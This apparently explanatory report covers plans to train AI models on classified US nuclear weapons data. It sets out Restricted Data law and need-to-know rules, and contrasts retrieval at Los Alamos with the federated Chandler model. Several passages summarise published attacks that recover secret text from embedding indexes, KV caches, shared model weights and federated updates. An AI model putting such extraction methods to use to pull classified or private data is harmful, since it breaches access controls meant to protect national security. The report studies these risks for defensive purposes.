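# Training frontier AI models on classified nuclear weapons data

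## How nuclear weapons information is classified and how a model takes it in

Three national laboratories design and maintain US nuclear weapons: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. They work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. Since 2025 they have run commercial artificial intelligence models on classified computers. That August, NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that the laboratory had moved to a classified network. Officials now want to train models on the classified records themselves.

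Giving a model a secret document along with a question can look the same to the user as training the model on that document, but only training changes the file that holds the model. That change may let someone get the secret back out. How much this matters depends on what the law counts as a nuclear secret and on what training does to the file.

### Restricted Data and ordinary secrets

American law has a category of classified information, called Restricted Data, that exists only for nuclear matters. The first Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, created the category and gave the Atomic Energy Commission sole authority over it, according to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018). The department has since taken the commission's place.

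Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, and section 11(y) of that version still carries the definition. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material in the production of energy.

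Data leave the category only when the government declassifies or removes them under section 142 of the same Act. "Design" here covers drawings and blueprints, the information in them, and the research data behind that information, so an experimental log can qualify just as a blueprint can.

The definition applies regardless of who wrote the data down or whether anyone marked it as classified. The classification of other government secrets, known as National Security Information, depends on both. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows information to be classified only if four conditions are met. An official with written authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight listed categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The official must also be able to identify or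 describe the damage that a leak would do.

Nuclear information, by contrast, is classified by default. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Introduction* to the department's classification rules, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed to be Restricted Data until the director of the Office of Classification rules on it. Such information is therefore nicknamed "born secret", a term Zhang and Henderson apply to AI models in *AI “Born Secret”?*

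The nickname somewhat overstates the contrast, because officials decide what is classified in both systems. *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the director to classify information only if it fits the definition and its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security." The director weighs seven criteria, including how widely known the information already is, whether it would help another state or a terrorist group, and whether publication would benefit the public. Significant doubt rules out classification, as it does under Obama's order. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that private parties generate without government involvement, and they must do so in writing. The systems still differ, at least inside the laboratories, in that nuclear information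 is treated as classified until an official decides, while other information is not.

National Security Information and Restricted Data also differ in how long they stay secret. An official who classifies National Security Information must set a date or event for its declassification, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for such things as human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Restricted Data has no such deadline. The Department of Energy must review each document before release, however old it is, and the regulations presume that detailed warhead designs stay secret even after the weapon is retired. If a model's weights count as Restricted Data, they will have no declassification date either.

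Much of what a weapons laboratory writes is unclassified. The same regulations presume that basic physics and mathematics are unclassified, along with the general effects of nuclear weapons and the date, place and approximate yield of American tests. An archive therefore mixes classified and unclassified material, often on one page. Authors must mark National Security Information portion by portion, but the Department of Energy lets each agency decide whether to do this for Restricted Data, so anyone assembling a training set from old reports could not rely on markings to remove the secret paragraphs. Removing them might not be enough either, because under Obama's order an official may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that they do not reveal individually.

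Formerly Restricted Data, another category, is still classified despite its name. Under the 1946 Act, soldiers who stored and maintained nuclear weapons needed the same slow background investigation as the people who designed them, and the armed forces rotated personnel too quickly for that. Congress addressed the problem in 1954 with what is now section 142(d), printed in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*. It lets the energy and defense departments jointly move information out of Restricted Data if the information relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and the rules for other defense secrets would protect it adequately. The information still may not go to another country without a formal agreement for cooperation. The two departments can also move weapon design information back into Restricted Data, so a fact's category can change after someone has trained a model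 on it.

### Clearances and need-to-know

Every classified document has a level as well as a category. The level reflects the harm a leak could do: exceptionally grave damage to national security for Top Secret, serious damage for Secret, and the "undue risk" of the director's test for Confidential Restricted Data. The label "Secret/Restricted Data" gives the level and then the category. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system set up with Amazon Web Services, which it described as the first with enterprise-wide authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data. The announcement lists simulation and data analytics among the system's uses but does not mention training models.

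A person needs a suitable clearance to see Restricted Data. According to a table in the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2020), a Q clearance covers Restricted Data at every level, while an L clearance covers it only at the Confidential level. The department's Top Secret clearance covers Top Secret National Security Information but no Restricted Data. Defense Department staff may instead see Restricted Data with a final Secret or Top Secret clearance from their own department, as appropriate.

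A clearance holder must also have a need-to-know, which Obama's order defines as a determination that the person requires specific information for an authorized government task. Nobody gets access solely through rank, office or clearance, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*. Two engineers with identical Q clearances may therefore have no right to read each other's files. Training makes this rule the hardest to enforce, because a single model may draw on both engineers' files when answering either of them.

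### What the weights are

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes weights as "the parameters that represent the model's learning."

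Training sets the model's weights. The computer takes a passage, checks the probability, p, that the model gave to the actual next token, and calculates a penalty, −log p. The penalty is about 4.6 if the model gave that token a 1% probability and about 0.1 if it gave it 90%. The computer then uses calculus to find which way a small change in each weight would lower the penalty, makes all those changes, and goes on to the next passage.

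Training on a passage slightly adjusts a great many numbers in the model, on top of the adjustments from every other passage. The passage itself is not stored as a separate record.

### One sentence, three routes

In an invented example, a lighthouse authority keeps the sentence "The lighthouse at Corrin Point has 214 steps" in a locked archive, and the sentence appears nowhere else.

The authority can let a model read the sentence. A keeper might paste it into the prompt, the text a user gives the model. Or the authority might set up retrieval access, in which a search program finds the relevant passage in the archive whenever someone asks a question and adds it to the prompt. Either way, the model has the sentence in its prompt and can answer "214".

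The sentence now exists in several places: the archive, the prompt, the computer's working memory, the answer, and any log of the conversation. The retrieval software may also keep an index, with a numerical summary of each passage. The model's weights have not changed, so if the authority deletes all these copies and the index, the model can no longer answer except by a lucky guess. The retrieval software can also check who is asking before it fetches anything, so need-to-know can still be enforced. AFCEA's *Sandia National Laboratories Develops Generative AI Platform* reports that Sandia's own chat system for sensitive but unclassified work cannot learn from earlier questions, which shows the same separation between text and weights.

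Continued pretraining is a different kind of method. The authority trains the model further on the whole archive, in the same way the model was first trained. When training reaches "The lighthouse at Corrin Point has", the model gives "214" a very low probability, so the penalty is high and the weights shift slightly to make "214" more likely after those words. Training then continues with the next part of the text, which is about the price of lamp oil.

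Searching the weights file will not find the sentence, because the file holds only numbers, but the model may now be able to produce it. A sentence that appeared once in training may leave nothing that anyone can recover. One that recurs in forty inspection reports may come back word for word, which is called memorization. In intermediate cases, the model gives "about 200 steps", or gives 214 only when a user phrases the question in a certain way. Deleting the archive changes none of this, because whatever trace the sentence left is in every copy of the weights.

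In fine-tuning, the authority selects the training material. Someone writes exercises such as "How many steps does the Corrin Point lighthouse have?" with the answer "214", and the computer usually applies the penalty only to the answer. The set is far smaller than a whole archive, and the computer may run through it several times. The original sentence need not appear in the set, so a model trained this way might reliably give the number but be unable to recite the sentence it came from. If the fact were classified, the rules would still protect it, because they cover information in any wording, including information that someone has "paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form."

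Either sort of training can alter every weight in the model. It can also leave them all alone and put the changes in an adapter, a small extra set of weights. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted table is

W' = W + BA

The new table is the old table, W, plus a correction, which is the product of two thin tables, B and A. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many as in W. Multiplying B by A gives a correction for every entry in W. During training the computer adjusts only B and A.

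Whatever remains of the lighthouse sentence is then in B and A, and removing them leaves W identical to the original table. An organization could in principle keep a separate adapter for each program and load it only for people with a need-to-know, which would restore some of the separation between programs that is lost by training on a pooled archive. The adapter file then becomes the sensitive object, and its small size makes it easier to lock up but also easier to steal.

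An engineer may instead merge the adapter by adding BA to W and saving only the result, W'. This spreads the trace over all 16.8 million numbers. Anyone with a clean copy of the base model can still find the trace, because subtracting W from W' gives BA, apart from rounding.

### Why the laboratories want to train

Retrieval keeps classified data out of a model's weights, so the case for training on the data depends on what retrieval cannot supply. Siva Rajamanickam, who led the three laboratories' joint project to train a model called Chandler, told Sandia Lab News that commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's mission because the specialized data are inside the laboratories. Retrieval can provide a missing page, but it is probably worse at providing familiarity with a field, such as knowing what an abbreviation meant in 1974 or which old report superseded another.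 A user may not know to ask for such things, and they may not appear in any single passage.

This argument is plausible, but the article gives no test scores to support it, and commercial models have already proved useful without Rajamanickam's remedy being an established part of their training. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) describes how laboratory staff used a licensed frontier commercial model, with guardrails configured for national security work, to design Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. Brandon Williams is the NNSA administrator and has a program to promote, but the example suggests that a commercial model can already do some weapons-related engineering.

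NNSA's computing managers still want to train models on classified data. Si Hammond, a program director there, said the agency would need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets." The news site The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was also preparing to let AI companies train models on classified military data, which until then the models could only read.

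As of December 2026, public sources confirm that commercial models run on the laboratories' classified computers and that the three laboratories have trained a shared prototype on their own data. Training on classified datasets is a stated need, and Williams writes that the Genesis Mission, a White House program linking the laboratories' supercomputers with AI, is meant to use such datasets. No one appears to have publicly announced training a commercial frontier model on Restricted Data, though such work could well go unannounced.

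If it does happen, officials will face questions that Congress is unlikely to have considered in 1954. The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, and someone will have to decide whether a table of numbers does either. The company that supplied W and the government whose data shaped BA may both have a claim to the sum. A user might get the model to disclose information outside their need-to-know that a librarian would have withheld. A thief with a copy could question it for years, and the answers may be worth more or less than a stolen blueprint. Britain, with which the United States shares some weapon design information, might ask for a copy. Years later, when part of the archive has become public or a better model is available, someone will have to decide whether the old weights can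 be cleaned and released or whether the only safe course is to destroy every copy.

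## Retrieval access at Los Alamos with OpenAI's o3

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, on the Venado supercomputer. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that the model would be "o1 or another o-series model" and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. The same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

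*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a report published by Vox, says that OpenAI representatives brought o3's weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards. Staff at the three laboratories now query the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

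The sources differ on when Venado moved to the classified network. Vox dates the move to August 2025 and says that researchers had first used the system for a wide range of science. An August 28 release from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) puts the move "earlier this year", which could mean August but more likely means an earlier month. So o3 may have run on Venado for about three months before the move, or hardly at all. The release lists the study of plutonium aging among the machine's new uses.

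No public source says whether o3 on Venado can search the laboratory's documents, whether anyone has trained it further, or how long the system keeps users' questions. Vox says the chatbot has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data, which could mean that it can search documents or just that users paste text into prompts. The article also says that the records from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests are "now training data for artificial intelligence", but does not say that this AI is o3. The phrase may refer to other models, or may loosely describe data that a model reads without being trained on it.

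### From a question to an answer

*Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot on Los Alamos's classified network that searches more than two million documents, including records from Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores for American weapons. The article does not say which language model Terrier uses, so Terrier may have no connection with o3. The article also leaves out much of the engineering, but most retrieval systems work in roughly the same way.

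The first step is to turn the archive into text. Many old records are typed or handwritten, and text-recognition software used to misread them so often that Terrier's index was unreliable. The Terrier team has been rescanning documents with better tools. It also uses language models to summarize each document and pick out keywords, which weapons experts can review. The summaries draw on secret documents, so they need protection too.

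The software then splits each document into passages, perhaps a few hundred words long, because a prompt has limited room. Each passage copies part of the original and is classified accordingly. But splitting can separate a passage from the page header that carried the classification marking, so the software must attach a classification level, a category and any access restriction to every passage.

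Next, a program called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that has the same length however long the passage is. Its training has taught it to give passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The collection of vectors is the index. When a user asks a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector as well, and the software compares the question's vector, q, with each passage's vector, p, using the cosine of the angle between them:

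cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

If a vector had only two numbers, the question "How many stairs are there at Corrin Point?" might become (0.6, 0.8), and the archive's sentence about the lighthouse's 214 steps might become (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, even though the question uses "stairs" and the sentence uses "steps". A passage about lamp oil at (0.8, −0.6) would score 0 against the question. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell what a passage says by looking at them.

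The software also has to remove anything the user is not authorized to see. Bartman reports that making sure users had the right clearance and need-to-know was one of the obstacles in building Terrier. Filtering passages before ranking them is safer than filtering afterwards, because gaps in the results would let a user infer that a relevant secret document exists.

The software pastes the best remaining passages into the prompt beside the question, which makes the prompt at least as sensitive as its most sensitive passage. While processing the prompt, the model caches intermediate calculations to save time. It then writes an answer, which may repeat or paraphrase the passages, and the system may log the whole exchange. None of these steps changes the model's weights.

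Retrieval at the laboratory creates an index, a prompt, a cache, an answer and perhaps a log, any of which may be classified. The prompt, the answer and the log are ordinary text, so the rules for secret documents fit them easily. The index and the cache are tables of numbers, so whether they need the same protection depends on whether someone can turn them back into text.

### Recovering text from vectors

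Short passages can often be recovered word for word from their vectors, although engineers have often assumed that a vector keeps only the gist. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that guesses a text, computes the guess's vector, compares it with the target vector and revises the guess repeatedly. The program recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. On hospital notes with fake names inserted by other researchers, it recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the notes exactly.

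With an OpenAI embedding model of the time, exact recovery fell from 61% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages of about 81 tokens, though the longer reconstructions still shared most of their words with the originals. Passages in a document archive are often longer still, so someone who stole an index would probably recover partial or inexact text more often than exact copies. Even partial text may reveal the secret if it is a single number.

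Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiments and confirmed both the main results and the weakness on long texts. They also recovered some passwords, which are a useful test because an embedding model is supposed to capture meaning and a password has little. Part numbers and measurements in an engineering archive are similar in that respect.

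Later work has extended the attack to newer embedding models and reduced the resources it needs. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the 2023 method to texts of 60 to 80 characters. With a newer OpenAI embedding model, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. They allowed at most five rounds of revision and used a simpler search than Morris and colleagues did for their best result, so the lower figures are not evidence that newer vectors are safer. The health prompts may also have been easy to recover because many use stock phrasing, and the experiment had no control to measure how much text the program could have produced correctly without the vector.

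The 2023 method needs a separate attacking program for each embedding model, and training one takes days. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method without that requirement. It took about 30 seconds per email on one graphics processor, and for every embedding model tested, more than 80% of the reconstructed emails from the energy company Enron leaked something about the original. The test was lenient, since another language model judged only whether the reconstruction gave away "any information", but that might be enough for an intelligence service.

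Defenses exist, but relying on them would be risky. Each has been shown to work only against particular attacks, and someone who stole an index could keep it until a better attack was developed. Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to each vector cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original level while reducing search quality by only about 2%, but Zhang and colleagues' method still worked at that level of noise. Seputis and Langerak had some success with storing the numbers less precisely, which also preserved search quality.

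The experiment closest to a weapons archive used images of pages. Some retrieval systems skip text conversion and store about a thousand vectors for each page image, one per small patch. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages, then used it to redraw pages outside its training data from their stored vectors alone. The redrawn pages contained 47% of the original words and 45% of the "sensitive tokens" (numbers, capitalized words and acronyms). When the researchers searched 19,252 pages using a redrawn page as the query, the original ranked first 98.4% of the time.

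Storing the vectors in random order cut word recovery to about 8%, but another model could largely restore the order, after which the original page ranked first 93.5% of the time. Merging vectors from different parts of the page also cut word recovery to about 8%, and the researchers found no way around that. The attack did worse on a second retrieval model, where it recovered fewer words than copying the most similar public page would have.

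None of these experiments used weapons documents. Morris and colleagues had the most trouble with specialized medical terms, so an archive full of unusual vocabulary may be harder to reconstruct. But someone who could steal a laboratory's index might also be able to steal its embedding model. It is sensible to give the index the same classification as the documents behind it. The department defines classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals" classified information, which seems broad enough to require this.

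### Caches and logs

A language model calculates sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in a prompt and uses them again for every token it writes afterwards. Storing them in a KV cache saves a great deal of computation. The cache can take up gigabytes, and operators sometimes move it from the processor to other memory or keep it for later use.

Luo, Shao and colleagues showed in *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) that someone with access to a cache and the model's weights can reconstruct what the user typed. They also built a defense that scrambles the cache and usually reduces speed by less than 1%. On Venado, both the cache and the weights are presumably inside the same security boundary, so an outsider would have to break in first. An insider who has access to the machine but no need-to-know for a particular program is the more likely problem.

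Sharing a cache between users can also leak information. It avoids processing the same report fifty times when fifty engineers ask about it, but the cached numbers for each token depend on everything before it in the prompt. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) describes a test in which researchers processed a piece of text containing a person's family name, followed by a piece that did not contain it, and cached the second piece. When they reused only that cached piece, the model revealed the name in 35 of 100 cases. In a weapons laboratory, the cache for a harmless report could carry traces of a restricted one that came before it in someone else's prompt. The researchers' remedy was to process each document alone before caching it.

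Even a clean shared cache may reveal information through timing. *CachePrune* (2026) explains that a quick response can show a user that someone else has already submitted the same text, and that repeated probes could gradually reveal a prompt. Luo and colleagues think such attacks are mostly impractical, because current software typically stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and an attacker would have to guess a whole block at once. This offers less protection for standard forms, where an attacker may already know 15 of the 16 tokens. Keeping each user's cache separate removes the risk but also eliminates most of the savings.

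According to German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, secure retrieval systems often delete questions and answers at the end of a session. This leaves less to steal, but it also makes it harder for an investigator to find out what a suspected spy asked. A laboratory that keeps its logs will also have real questions with worked answers, which are attractive material for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on them would put the secrets that retrieval had kept out of the weights into them.

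### Does the weights file stay unclassified?

German reports that companies selling retrieval to the government present it as a way to let a model use secrets without learning them. The claim is right about the contents of the weights file, and an engineer could check it with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from a file that will almost certainly change if the file does. If the fingerprint of o3's weights on Venado matched that of OpenAI's copy, years of classified questions would have left nothing in the file.

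Separate handling rules tend to require that items in classified surroundings be marked or reviewed, even if they are unclassified. A Defense Department checklist, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026), requires staff to mark all equipment, media and documents in such spaces, including unclassified ones, so that nobody assumes an unmarked item is unclassified. The checklist is not an Energy Department rule, but the Energy Department takes a similar approach to documents. *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, a notice from the department's contractor UCOR, explains that even unclassified material needs review if it falls within a subject that has classification guidance. Only a derivative classifier, someone trained and appointed for the task, can do the review.

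A derivative classifier cannot read billions of weights the way they would read a report, so they would have to rely on the file's fingerprint and on records of who had handled it. The drive may also hold fragments of other files, even if the weights are unchanged. A cautious official could therefore treat the laboratory's copy of o3 as classified while an identical copy in a commercial data center remained unclassified.

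The classification matters little while the file stays where it is, since OpenAI has its own copy and does not need the briefcases back. It would matter if the contract ended and someone had to remove the model, or if engineers wanted to take out a version they had adapted. Moving Venado to classified use has also had lasting consequences. Vox reports that the move cut off several unclassified research projects, and that this was one big reason for planning two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. NNSA (2026) has chosen Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build them.

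### Answers that no document contains

Retrieval systems check whether a user may read each passage, but not necessarily whether the user may read what follows from several passages together. Suppose a lighthouse authority treats the height of the Corrin Point lamp as secret but lets its accountants see everything else. One passage gives the number of steps in the lighthouse as 214, and a mason's old invoice gives the height of each step as 18 centimeters. An accountant who asks how high the lamp is may get the answer "about 38.5 meters", although no document contains that figure and the accountant had permission to read both sources.

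Obama's order already accounts for compilations that are more sensitive than their parts. People could always combine documents by hand, but they had to find them first. Terrier's manager, Tiffany Clendenin, told Bartman that a person would need something like 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of the laboratory's documents. An archive that large is partly protected by being hard to search, and Terrier is designed to make searching it easy. Terrier also connects collections that used to be separate, which is where unexpected combinations are most likely.

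The software could label each answer with the highest classification of any passage behind it. That would give a minimum, but the lighthouse answer needs a higher label than either of its sources. A derivative classifier could judge the answer properly, but a heavily used chatbot would produce far more new text than people could review. The laboratories have dealt with unreviewed computer output for decades and have a handling label for it. An answer could also be too sensitive for the network that displays it, as when Secret passages together reveal something Top Secret.

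Training does not avoid this problem, because a model that had learned both facts could do the same multiplication. But retrieval produces a list of the passages used in the answer, and if the laboratory keeps that list, a reviewer can see how the facts were combined.

### What retrieval offers and where it falls short

The strongest practical argument for retrieval is that mistakes are easier to correct. The laboratory can delete a document that should never have been in the collection, along with everything derived from it, or change an engineer's access the same afternoon. It can also replace o3 with a newer model and keep the same library, whereas with training, the newer model would have to be trained on the documents again.

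The main weakness of retrieval is that it gives the model little of the archive at a time. If a system puts 20 passages into a prompt, each from a different document, the model receives parts of 0.001% of a two-million-document archive. That is enough for a question with an answer on a particular page, but it works poorly for questions such as how engineers' views of a material changed over forty years, or which problems keep recurring under different names. Terrier's summaries and follow-up questions help, and a model that could run hundreds of searches on its own would help more, though each additional search is another chance to combine passages in a way nobody has reviewed. Retrieval also cannot find a document that the scanner misread or that nobody has put online. Grider showed Vox a library of magnetic tapes with nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps them off any accessible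 network.

The organization of the weapons complex also limits retrieval. Terrier searches collections held at Los Alamos, but an engineer there may need a record from Livermore or a production plant. In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data that connects its laboratories, plants and other sites and will host its first projects under the Genesis Mission. The cloud should make searches across sites technically easier, but according to the announcement, it will maintain boundaries between the organizations that use it. Sharing a network doesn't give users permission to read another laboratory's files, and a retrieval system can't add files to the prompt without that permission. Sandia's researchers argue that retrieval is not enough and have tried to get the benefit of all three laboratories' data by training a model on it.

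## Chandler, a model trained on the weapons laboratories' own data

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained a language model together and named it Chandler, after a city in Arizona that serves as a symbolic midpoint between them. NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program paid for the project, and the laboratories had a prototype by December 2025, after about a year's work. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes the purpose as AI for "ND applications", presumably nuclear deterrence, and expresses hope that the work will shorten modernization projects that take more than a decade.

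The team objects to retrieval mostly because a search system at one laboratory cannot fetch documents that the others are not permitted to share. In *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, Carlson (2026), a Sandia data scientist, argues that the knowledge in those documents would still be useful at all three laboratories. He wants to "share the model without sharing the data".

A rule that stops a Los Alamos engineer from reading a Sandia report presumably also stops a colleague from telling the engineer what the report says, but a model trained on the report might reveal its contents. The plan therefore makes sense only if a model can pass on something useful from the report that the rule was not meant to protect.

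### What the laboratories trained

The team started from Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and later used NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion. Anyone can download the weights of these models. The training so far has used only text, which leaves out the drawings and photographs in an engineering archive.

Llama's training data stop at December 2023, so the team ran its test with papers posted since January 2024, which were not in those data. The papers came from arXiv, a public site for scientific papers, and totaled about 2 billion tokens. The team split them evenly among the three laboratories and could then compare a model trained at three sites with one trained on the whole collection in one place. The laboratories cannot run that comparison on their internal documents, because nobody may put all those documents in one place.

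Sandia's first set of internal documents contained about 150 million tokens. At 500 tokens to a page, that is about 300,000 pages. This is probably a small selection, given that Terrier searches more than two million documents at Los Alamos alone. Carlson adds that the three laboratories' contributions were uneven.

For the public papers, the team used continued pretraining, with two passes over the text. Carlson reports these training times:

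| Model size | All the papers in one place | Sandia's third alone | Three laboratories together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | in progress |

The largest model took less time than the middle one because it ran on 64 processors instead of four. Ideally, three sites working at once would take a third as long as one site, or 15 hours for the 8-billion-parameter model. They took 28 hours, partly because the laboratories have to wait for one another and partly because the figure can include time a job spent in a supercomputer's queue.

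Carlson gives no accuracy scores for the three-site models, so the best published evidence that the method works comes from the Energy Department's civilian laboratories. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that trained an older 7-billion-weight Llama model at four supercomputers, each using a different kind of chemistry exercise. Over eight rounds, the average penalty on unseen exercises fell from 1.39 to 0.37, which means the probability that the model typically gave to the right token rose from about 25% to about 69%. The shared model also beat every model trained at a single site.

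That is encouraging, but tidy exercises are easier to learn from than old reports. Carlson found that adding reinforcement learning, in which a second language model rates the first one's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely, improved performance. It cost much more than continued pretraining, and the improvement suggests that the model still had a good deal to learn after continued pretraining on the archive.

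### Were the documents classified?

Public sources do not state whether the documents were classified. Sandia Lab News calls them datasets that are "not easily shareable". A talk abstract published by NVIDIA (2025) calls them "internal scientific documents" and mentions restrictions on sharing them between the laboratories. Kotevska and colleagues refer to "proprietary data". All three descriptions would fit either classified reports or unclassified engineering notes that a laboratory wants to keep to itself.

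Two sources hint that some of Chandler's training was classified. NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases*, a page of product documentation, describes Chandler as training across three "classified systems". That is the vendor's wording, but Kotevska and colleagues, who include members of the Sandia team, similarly report that the laboratories deployed the training software on classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan, and then used it on their proprietary data. Their instructions for repeating the work also mention a "classified portion" that nobody outside NNSA's facilities can reproduce.

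So at least some of the work took place on classified computers. But classified computers can also process unclassified documents, so the "classified portion" might be the data or only the machines. None of these sources mentions Restricted Data.

In December 2025, Hammond said NNSA "is going to need" the ability to train on classified datasets. Around the same time, NNSA asked companies and universities for ideas on classified AI development and on preparing data for training. By September 2026 the laboratories had working software on classified machines, which is most of what Hammond had asked for. Chandler's published base models are openly released, so even if the laboratories have since trained it on classified data, that would not be a case of a company's closed frontier model being trained on nuclear secrets.

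### Averaging three models into one

Chandler's training method is called federated learning. Kotevska and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Brendan McMahan and others with formalizing it. A server sends identical weights to each laboratory. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents, which stay at the laboratory, and sends the changed weights back. The server averages the three sets and sends out the result to start the next round.

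In the standard version, federated averaging, the server calculates each new weight as

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the values that the three laboratories arrived at, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the amounts of data they trained on.

Suppose a weight starts the round at 0.50. Sandia trains on 150 million tokens and moves it to 0.56. Los Alamos trains on 100 million and leaves it at 0.50, and Livermore trains on 50 million and moves it to 0.44. (All of these numbers are invented except Sandia's 150 million.) The new value is

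(150 × 0.56 + 100 × 0.50 + 50 × 0.44) / 300 = 0.52

If the server took a plain average, ignoring the amounts of data, the result would be 0.50, and the round would have changed nothing. The choice of average matters for Chandler because the laboratories' collections differ in size. Sandia Lab News reports that the software averages the weights but doesn't give the formula.

The server repeats the calculation for every weight in the model, and it needs room for several copies at once. Carlson puts one copy of the 70-billion model at about 130 gigabytes, which strained the shared computers that coordinate the work. (Carlson describes this as 32-bit storage, but 70 billion 32-bit numbers would fill 280 gigabytes, so the figure must be for 16-bit storage.)

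The team first used swarm learning, in which the weights pass directly between sites and a randomly chosen laboratory averages them each round. For the larger models it switched to a central server, because the laboratories' machines lacked the memory to hold enough copies of the model. Carlson's diagram places that server at Sandia, so Sandia receives the other two laboratories' weights separately, before averaging hides the differences between them.

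The heads of the computing program at the three laboratories allowed these transfers in a memorandum of understanding. Jen Gaudioso, who directs the program at Sandia, told Sandia Lab News that the memorandum covers data management and the protocols for transferring weights. The article does not say what classification, if any, the memorandum gives the weights.

### Does sending the weights send the data?

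The server can subtract the weights it sent out from the weights a laboratory returned to see exactly what the laboratory's training changed. A language model has a table with a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest designs, a training step changes only the rows for tokens in the text. If the laboratory had trained on a single sentence, comparing the table before and after would give a list of the words in it.

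Researchers have recovered much more than that. Kotevska and colleagues cite 2019 work by Zhu and colleagues and 2020 work by Geiping and colleagues on reconstructing training examples from model updates. The attack broadly resembles the one on search indexes. A program revises a guessed example until the update it would have caused matches the real one.

Chandler's updates are much harder to attack. In the test on public papers, the model trained twice on Sandia's share of 709 million tokens over eight rounds, so each update combined the effects of about 177 million tokens. On the same schedule, each update from the 150 million tokens of internal documents would cover about 38 million tokens. The effects of any one page would be mixed with those of tens of thousands of others. Nobody knows how much protection this gives, and Kotevska and colleagues list measuring such leakage in large deployed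 systems as an unsolved problem.

Anyone who receives the weights has the easier option of using the model. They can ask it questions, or give it the opening of a document and see how it continues. Mixing millions of tokens into one update does not prevent this, because a laboratory is supposed to send back a working model.

Encryption can let a server compute the average without seeing the separate contributions, but this gives limited protection with only three participants. In the example above, Sandia knows that its own value was 0.56 and that the average was 0.52, so it can work out the other two laboratories' combined value, 0.48, but not what each contributed.

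All three laboratories belong to the same agency and employ people with clearances, so leakage between them would breach need-to-know without giving a secret to a foreign government. But the exchange puts copies of the model at three sites, and a thief needs only the least protected one. Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Argonne have developed TraMark, a method that gives each participant's copy a hidden mark so investigators could trace a leaked model to its source. According to Kotevska and colleagues, it worked almost perfectly in a demonstration with ten participants and a standard set of small images. That demonstration was much smaller in scale than a language model with 70 billion weights, and tracing a leaked model does not undo the leak.

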